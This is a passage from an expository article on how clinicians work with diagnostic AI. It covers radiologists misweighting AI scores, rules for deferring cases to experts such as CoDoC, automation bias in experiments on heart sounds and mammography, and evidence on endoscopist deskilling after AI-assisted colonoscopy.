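The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's score as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a finding, and the AI gives this patient 30 percent. To someone who knows nothing else, that score is a reason for concern. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 40 percent. If the AI usually gives about 60 percent to X-rays with such a shadow, 30 percent is low, and she should reduce her estimate. If she forgets that she and the AI are looking at the same shadow, she counts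 the score as further evidence for the finding and raises her estimate instead.

The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised their average estimate, though the correct calculation would have lowered it. In 22.5 percent of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the shared evidence would move her estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI made the answers worse. In another 52 percent, she might move it in the right direction but too far, and the AI made the answers slightly worse. The AI improved the answers considerably in the remaining quarter, and the gains and losses almost canceled out.

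The formula describes the radiologists' answers but does not prove that they reason this way. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The weights varied between radiologists, and about 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

Experience might correct these mistakes, but the evidence is unclear. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or simply stopped challenging its findings. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

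### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own, it may be better to let one or the other decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out whether the AI, a radiologist without AI, or a radiologist with AI should decide each case, given the AI's score. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a finding.

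For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy left almost everything to the AI if a miss cost less than $100. When a miss cost enough, radiologists read 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's opinion. The policy with the fewest costly errors was more accurate than having radiologists read everything and saved $4.90 per patient. Perfect Bayesians would have used the AI's help much more often. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to" AI rather than "with" it, unless someone can correct their mistakes.

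They calculated this policy from the experiment and did not try it in a hospital. It applies to one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reads the whole X-ray. Radiologists may also behave differently if they know that the AI has already handled the easy cases. The AI dates from 2019, so a better one would probably handle a larger share of cases.

### Learning when to hand over a case

Having programs hand over cases to a person is an old idea. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a program should decline to answer, given a fixed penalty for declining. His rule depends only on the program's confidence, but handing over a difficult case doesn't help if the person is likely to get it wrong too.

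Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore included the expert in the calculation. With a cost for asking, the program should hand over a case when:

chance that the expert is right − cost of asking > chance that the model is right

The penalty for handing over a case is measured in errors, so a penalty of 0.05 means that the expert's time on 100 cases counts as much as 5 errors. Suppose the model has an 85 percent chance of being right about an X-ray, and the radiologist has a 92 percent chance. With a penalty of 0.05, the case goes to the radiologist, because 0.92 minus 0.05 is 0.87, which is more than 0.85. With a penalty of 0.10, the result is 0.82, so the case stays with the model. If the model has only a 60 percent chance of being right but the radiologist has a 55 percent chance, the model should keep the case despite its low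 confidence.

Nobody knows these chances in advance, so the system has to learn them from cases with a known answer and a record of what the expert said. Mozannar and Sontag, who were both at MIT, added "hand over" to the model's list of possible answers. For each training example, the model minimizes:

−log(probability of the correct diagnosis) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(probability of "hand over")

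The model therefore learns to hand over the cases the expert tends to get right. If the expert is good at diagnosing one group of patients, a model with limited data can specialize in the others.

They tested this on five findings in chest X-rays, using a simulated expert. In one version, the expert was always right when the X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube, and right 70 percent of the time otherwise. The idea was that doctors may know more about patients who already have such devices. MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in* reports that for enlarged hearts, the combination did 8 percent better than either the model or the expert alone, as measured by AUC.

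This shows that the method can find a pattern in an expert's errors, but the researchers had created this pattern themselves and based it on something visible in the image. A real radiologist's errors may instead depend on how tired she is or on a detail in the patient's notes. The system would also need some examples of each new radiologist's work.

### CoDoC

Mozannar and Sontag trained the diagnostic model and the handover rule together, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial program it isn't allowed to modify. CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, works with any program that produces a score. For each past case, it learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease, and it never uses the image (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven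 deferral*).

For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right. It smooths these estimates across neighboring scores because few patients have the disease, which makes the raw estimates erratic. The hospital chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. Typically the AI decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians read those in between. No human is in the loop for the cases the AI decides, whereas clinicians in the MASAI trial read every mammogram.

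In a simulation with mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false alarms than the usual double reading while finding as many cancers. It also reduced the radiologists' reading by two-thirds.

The chest X-ray results were more mixed. They came from 23,954 people at tuberculosis screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where staff use X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on half of these cases and tested it with five commercial AI programs on the other half. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4 percent and a specificity of 62.4 percent.

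| AI program | Sensitivity, AI alone | Sensitivity, with CoDoC | Specificity, AI alone | Specificity, with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

CoDoC improved on the first three programs, with radiologists reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. The radiologists were no better than these programs overall, but they were right on enough of the cases the programs got wrong to make the combination more accurate. With programs 4 and 5, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by about one percentage point, which Dvijotham and colleagues did not count as an improvement.

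To test whether a better handover rule could have done more, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the same cases they tested it on and use up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it could hardly improve on the two strongest programs. The radiologists may still have known things those programs missed, but the AI's score did not indicate which cases to give them.

All of these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" in their summary for DeepMind, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The simulations assume that a clinician who receives a case from CoDoC would decide exactly as clinicians did when they read every case. She might be more careful if she knew that the case was difficult for the AI, or she might give that too much weight. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice another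 disease, but no radiologist would read the X-rays left to the AI.

Some evidence suggests that telling clinicians about a handover can do harm. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study by Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians who were told a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model. A hospital could reduce this risk by mixing handed-over cases with others and hiding the AI's score. Another reason to hide the score is that CoDoC mostly hands over cases with middling scores, and Agarwal and colleagues found that such scores made radiologists less accurate.

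Handing over cases can also affect groups of patients differently. In the British data, CoDoC handed over more women older than 70, for whom the AI was less accurate, although it was not given their ages. But in a simulation with tweets, Mozannar and Sontag found that handing over cases can make a bias worse. Their model's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Adding a nearly unbiased simulated expert, with a rule that compared the model's confidence with the expert's, widened the gap to 45 points. A hospital would therefore have to check the combined system for each group, even if it had already checked the AI and the clinicians separately.

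### When the AI is confidently wrong

The most serious objection to handing over cases is that an AI can be confidently wrong, and then nobody checks its answer. Mozannar and Sontag saw this happen with one of the simpler rules they tested. Most chest X-rays do not show any given finding, so the model was very confident whenever it predicted that a finding was absent. A rule based only on its confidence never handed over those X-rays, including the ones where the model had missed something. Uncertainty sampling also overlooks confident errors when it selects examples for people to label.

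The problem gets worse when the patients or equipment change. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that chest X-ray models trained on one collection of images often do badly on others, and that medical imaging models are often overconfident when they are wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites tests of models that describe brain scans in words. When these models were wrong, their average stated confidence was between 82 and 97 percent. In work on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that confidence was a useful guide to errors on clean images, but no longer useful after the images changed.

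CoDoC partly addresses the objection because it does not assume that the AI's confidence is justified. If an AI is often wrong when its score is very low, and clinicians are usually right about those cases, CoDoC will learn to hand them to clinicians. The British results also include every confident error the AI made, and the combination still performed better.

But CoDoC cannot distinguish between two patients with the same score. Suppose 1,000 X-rays have very low scores, and 10 of the patients have tuberculosis. A radiologist would find 8 of the 10 but would raise 50 false alarms. Unless the hospital considers a missed case more than six times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule leaves all 1,000 to the AI, which clears them. The 8 patients the radiologist would have found go home undiagnosed, even though the rule is working as intended.

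A system that examines the image itself could in principle pick out some of those patients, but this has been difficult. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested two such systems on photographs of the eye. Both began by handing over images they would have misread, but their choices soon got worse as they handed over more. One had mainly learned to hand over images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it could read them correctly.

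The objection doesn't rule out handing over cases, because radiologists who read everything also miss disease. It matters most after a change that the system wasn't trained on, such as a new scanner. To detect the effects of such a change, a hospital needs radiologists to read a random sample of the cases the AI doesn't hand over, without seeing its answers. The sample has to be large. If the AI misses 10 patients in 1,000, a sample of 100 X-rays would include only one of them on average, and the radiologist might miss that one too.

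## Heart sounds: can physicians notice that the AI is failing?

Hospitals often rely on physicians to notice when an AI system they use starts to fail. To test whether physicians do, Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers made the AI worse as the session went on.

### An AI that got worse

The participants listened through headphones while a screen showed the sound as a picture, and they could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96 percent of the time in earlier testing. But the researchers had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different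 recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half used cognitive forcing, which meant they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change theirs. Their first answers also measured how well they did without the AI.

With the AI, participants classified 81 percent of the first ten recordings correctly, but only 58 percent of the last ten. The unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings or tiredness probably don't explain the fall. The two tests of oversight give opposite results in every block of ten:

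| Recordings | AI alone | Participants with AI | Did they beat the AI alone? | Did they do at least as well as unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% | No | No shortfall reported |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | more than 60% | Yes | No |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | more than 50% | Yes | No |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

While the AI was accurate, the participants made its results worse. Once it became inaccurate, they caught some of its errors but would have done better without it. They beat the AI in the last block, but this means very little because tossing a coin would have scored 50 percent. Anyone who had realized that the AI was always wrong in that block could have scored 100 percent by reversing its answers.

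Schlicker and colleagues had expected cognitive forcing to help, but in the last block participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers had been more accurate, but they then abandoned some of them. Individual scores varied so much that a gap this large between two groups of 24 would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Over the whole session the groups did about equally well, so it is safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

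Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed a decline. Participants who had judged first were no more likely to notice.

### Why deferring looked reasonable

Suppose a physician is right about 80 percent of recordings by herself, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. In 1,000 recordings, an AI that is right 96 percent of the time would disagree with her on 224 and be right on 192 of those. If she believes the advertised figure, she should usually give way. But that policy becomes a bad one as the AI declines, and all she can see is how often they disagree:

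| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10 recordings | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5 | 20% |
| 0% | 8 | 0% |

When the AI's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, a physician sees about two extra disagreements in ten recordings, which could easily be bad luck. She may also think that her own judgment is getting worse. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their first answers during the session, although their accuracy did not fall. Their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led physicians to question themselves instead of the machine. Even in the block where the AI got everything wrong, average trust in it was 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, down from 3.4 at the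 start.

This explanation works less well for the last block. Eight disagreements in ten would be extremely unlikely if the AI were as good as advertised, and should have made anyone suspicious.

The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no measurable difference, but a sample this small could miss one. The AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might develop over months or come and go. The last block combined the AI's worst answers with mismatched pictures, so their separate effects are unknown. Participants knew little about the patient beyond age group and sex. A physician at the bedside would know more but would probably have less time.

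Time pressure may make bad advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and, after a two-week break, with an AI. In about 7 percent of the assessments, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

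### Errors the AI causes and errors it shares

Even experienced specialists often agree with wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were right for all ten practice mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent.

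Experience may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. False AI findings strongly influenced the inexperienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI.

The mammogram figures do not show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and some radiologists might have misjudged the second set even without AI. To measure how many errors AI causes, researchers need to know what the same or similar people would have decided without it.

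In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 lung tissue cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those 120 (78 percent) the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without AI. The other 12 were errors the pathologist made only with AI.

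Twelve is still a large share of the readings where harm was possible. The pathologists would have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so the AI's mistakes led them to miss at least 31 percent of the diagnoses they would otherwise have gotten right. This estimate is rough because all eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings come from only about 15 cases.

Two other experiments allow a similar comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with respiratory failure. Some descriptions came with predictions from a deliberately biased AI, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care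 Consultations*, ran an AI during every consultation but hid its suggestions from the physician in about half of them. This let them count how often physicians reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. The AI's maker is among the affiliations listed on that study.

The table compares these results with those of Alberdi and colleagues, who studied cancers that software had not marked on mammograms. Each row counts errors differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

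| Experiment | What counts as an error | With the faulty AI output | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Pathologist wrong where the AI was wrong | 78% | 68% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Physician's first diagnosis the same as the AI's wrong one | 56% | 39% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinician wrong about a cause of respiratory failure | 38% | 27% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Reader missed a cancer the software had not marked | 79% | 54% |

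Faulty AI output added between 10 and 25 percentage points to the error rate, although the difference between simulated consultations could be due to chance. In every row, at least two-thirds of the errors would probably have happened anyway. These errors still matter because hospitals hope a second opinion will catch them, and when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement is likely to reassure everybody.

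Wrong advice can mislead physicians just as much when they believe it comes from a person as when they believe it comes from a computer. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, and each participant received two pieces that were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group of physicians. A hospital therefore can't judge how much its physicians rely on an AI by asking what they think of it.

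Gaube and colleagues also report that 28 percent of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while another 28 percent rejected all the wrong advice. Similar figures could arise even if all the radiologists were equally gullible, because each received only two pieces of wrong advice. If they had all had an even chance of resisting each piece, about a quarter would have fallen for both and a quarter for neither.

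### Rejecting correct advice

Physicians can also fail by ignoring AI when it is correct. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases may need a new valve. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without AI. An expert panel had judged that 100 of them showed severe stenosis, and the AI flagged all 100. The cardiologists found 79.4 percent of the severe cases without AI and 83.8 percent with it, an increase that could be due to chance. Even with the AI's correct flags, each cardiologist missed about 16 of the 100 on average.

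Most of the misses were "low-gradient" cases, in which the valve is narrow but the pressure difference across it is not high. The cardiologists found 66 percent of these without AI and 72 percent with it. One cardiologist with more than five years' experience since certification did not improve, which Playford and colleagues attribute to settled habits.

The cardiologists may have had better reasons than habit. The AI automatically applied the guideline threshold for valve-opening area, and the study used the same threshold to define severe low-gradient disease, so the perfect score partly follows from the definitions. Severe low-gradient disease is also hard to confirm from an ultrasound alone, and the AI flagged 18 of the 50 patients whom the panel judged to have only moderate stenosis. Even so, 100 of its 118 flags were right by the panel's standard, so cardiologists should usually have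 accepted them. The AI's maker sponsored the study and may prefer an explanation that blames the physicians.

The pathologists in the lung pathology trial made many errors of this kind. The AI was right in 97.7 percent of readings, while the pathologists were right in 91.7 percent with its help and 83.2 percent without it. They therefore passed the second test of oversight easily but failed the first. The AI had given the correct diagnosis in roughly 350 of the about 440 readings they got wrong with its help, so they erred far more often by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice.

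If an AI is nearly always right, training physicians to be more suspicious of it could increase total errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's advice too little weight on average, and the lung pathologists seem to have done the same. But suspicion is useful when the AI fails, as it did in the heart-sound experiment, and physicians need some way to tell when it has failed.

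### Does judging first help?

The argument for cognitive forcing is that a physician who has examined the evidence and committed to an answer can compare the AI's answer with her own. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may look mainly for evidence that supports it. But she could also become anchored to her own answer and ignore good advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found some evidence of both effects. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. After seeing the AI's answers, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including 5 percent of the ones that conflicted with the AI's.

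For findings on which experts usually agree, radiologists who judged first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for those who saw its answer immediately. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. Judging first brought no overall gain because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. It did not take noticeably longer either, contrary to a common objection.

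Physicians sometimes change their first answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image of the ear and then saw the AI's recommendation. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer 79 percent of the time. They corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. This willingness to change helps when the AI is reliable, but the heart-sound participants showed the same willingness when the AI was failing.

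So a physician who judges before seeing the AI's answer still cannot know from this whose answer to prefer. Requiring her to judge first may still be worthwhile, because the practice could protect her skill and the hospital would have a record of how she performs without AI.

### Showing the AI's doubts and reasons

An AI could display its uncertainty so that physicians know when to be careful. Gaube and colleagues favor this because the physicians in their experiment felt less confident when they gave a wrong diagnosis. A display that confirmed those doubts might lead some of them to look again.

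Physicians may not use such a display as its designers intend. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60 percent or higher. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20 percent of the findings in which the AI had 55 to 59 percent confidence, but 48 percent of those in which it had 60 to 65 percent. The AI's confidence was almost the same in both ranges, so the triangle probably influenced the radiologists much more than the number did. Among radiologists who made their own judgments before seeing the AI's answers, the increase was smaller, from 25 to 40 percent.

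A failing AI may also stay confident, in which case the display would reassure physicians at the worst time.

Explanations are supposed to let a physician check the AI's reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps, which color the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the AI. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An attentive clinician might have concluded that the AI was estimating age instead of looking for pneumonia.

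That rarely seems to have happened. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. The biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had expected participants to notice the obviously irrelevant heatmaps.

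A heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence, but the clinician has to judge whether evidence from that place makes sense. The participants were fairly young and were not radiologists, so specialists might do better. Explanations may also help a little when the AI works properly. The ordinary AI raised accuracy by 2.9 points alone and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent with AI alone and to 88.5 percent with AI and explanations. The extra gain from explanations was not statistically significant.

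### Monitoring by the hospital

A hospital can see a pattern across many patients that no single physician can. If 24 physicians like the imaginary one who is right 80 percent of the time each listen to ten patients, they should disagree with the AI about 62 times in 240 when its accuracy is 90 percent, and about 106 times when its accuracy is 60 percent. Each physician would see only about two extra disagreements, but an increase of 44 across the group would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

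This only works if physicians record their judgments before seeing the AI's. If they see its answer first and adopt it, the record won't show a disagreement even when the AI is wrong. Cognitive forcing could therefore help a hospital discover a fault even if it doesn't help the individual physician correct it.

A rise in disagreements would not show whether the AI, the physicians or the patients had changed. To find out, the hospital would need to check a sample of cases with a reliable test, such as a heart ultrasound. It could also watch for sudden changes in how often the AI reports disease, or in its results for particular groups of patients, as Schlicker and colleagues recommend. Neither method would catch every fault. For example, if the AI started to miss as many murmurs as it falsely reported, the number of abnormal results would stay the same.

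The case for monitoring rests mostly on this reasoning, because the heart-sound experiment did not test monitoring. Hospitals can also fail to monitor. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a widely discussed failure of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was already in clinical use when outside researchers measured its AUC at only 0.63, not far above guessing, and routine use had not revealed the problem. For monitoring to work, hospitals would have to assign someone to check the figures and give that person the authority to switch the AI off.

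## Colonoscopy: do supervisors lose their skill?

A physician who can no longer do a task is less able to catch an AI's mistakes at it. Bainbridge predicted that operators who only watch a machine would lose their skill, a loss researchers now call *deskilling*. Some of the most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, because endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, may work with AI one day and without it the next, and clinics routinely record their findings.

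### Boxes on a live video

An endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while she checks the bowel wall on a screen for polyps. These are small growths, and she looks especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video as it plays and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether to remove the growth, so she is the human in the loop. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it will miss a polyp behind a fold she doesn't examine.

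The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is her *adenoma detection rate*, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. A clinic can't count the adenomas she misses, because nobody knows how many each patient has. But if two endoscopists see similar patients, the one who finds adenomas in more of them is probably searching more carefully. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026), each additional percentage point in the rate is associated with a roughly 3 percent lower risk of a cancer that appears after the colonoscopy and before the next one is due. The measure is crude because it depends on the patients' age and sex and doesn't count further adenomas in the same patient.

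Endoscopists usually find more adenomas with AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes two randomized trials in which the detection rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Studies of routine practice have mostly found no benefit. An exception is Dominitz, Gawron and McKee's *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2026), which reports a trial that gave AI devices to randomly chosen American veterans' hospitals. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

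### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well endoscopists perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centers introduced AI in November and December 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was used, so the same endoscopists continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

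The researchers looked at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months or so before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the AI.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
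| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The rate fell at all four centers.

The second test of oversight compares the human and AI together with the human alone, and its result now depends on when the hospital measures the human alone. After AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when they used it and 22.4 percent when they didn't, so the AI seemed to help, although a gap of this size could easily be chance. But before the introduction, they had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because regular use of it had already made the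 doctors in the comparison group worse.

If the usual link with cancer held, a lasting fall of six points would mean roughly a fifth more cancers after colonoscopy. The harm could be smaller, because endoscopists did not find fewer advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. They found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but these figures are based on only about 90 advanced adenomas.

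### Did the AI cause the fall?

The patients may have differed between the two periods. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. It is also unclear whether the endoscopists were more rushed, since the extra diagnostic work partly replaced screening. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped answer this.

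The study also had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed that winter.

A few doctors account for much of the result. Among the five women, the detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Among the 14 men, it fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. There is no obvious reason AI would deskill women so much more, and some of these doctors may have had unusually high detection rates that autumn by chance. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Very high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody's skill has changed, a pattern called regression to the mean. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the rates at the two centers that started lowest, and those fell by about 1 and 4 points.

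Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If the doctors had started to wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching, they might have continued to search less when the AI was off. That habit might disappear within weeks, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild, but either could lower the detection rate, so the rate alone can't show which one occurred.

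Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that endoscopists may search less for polyps but pay more attention to other work, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this is harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails. That is possible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In their reply to these and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

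### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or more across in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they used AI, 26.7 percent while they used it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

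The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study's confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland, so a real decline is still possible.

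*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, is closer to the Polish study in design. A Japanese center installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with a rate of at least 25 percent improved. This counts against the idea that switching between working with and without AI is harmful in itself. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the AI.

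A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors had found larger adenomas significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The two groups of patients may also have differed, since the researchers matched them instead of assigning them at random. Randomized trials give little support to the distraction theory. Across three trials that Altal and colleagues pooled, less experienced endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 9.0 percent of patients with AI and 9.3 percent without it, although these trials were too small to rule out a modest drop in detection with AI.

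The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is therefore weak. It is more plausible that some of them search less carefully on days without AI, but only the Polish study supports this, and its result could have other explanations.

### Trainees who never learn

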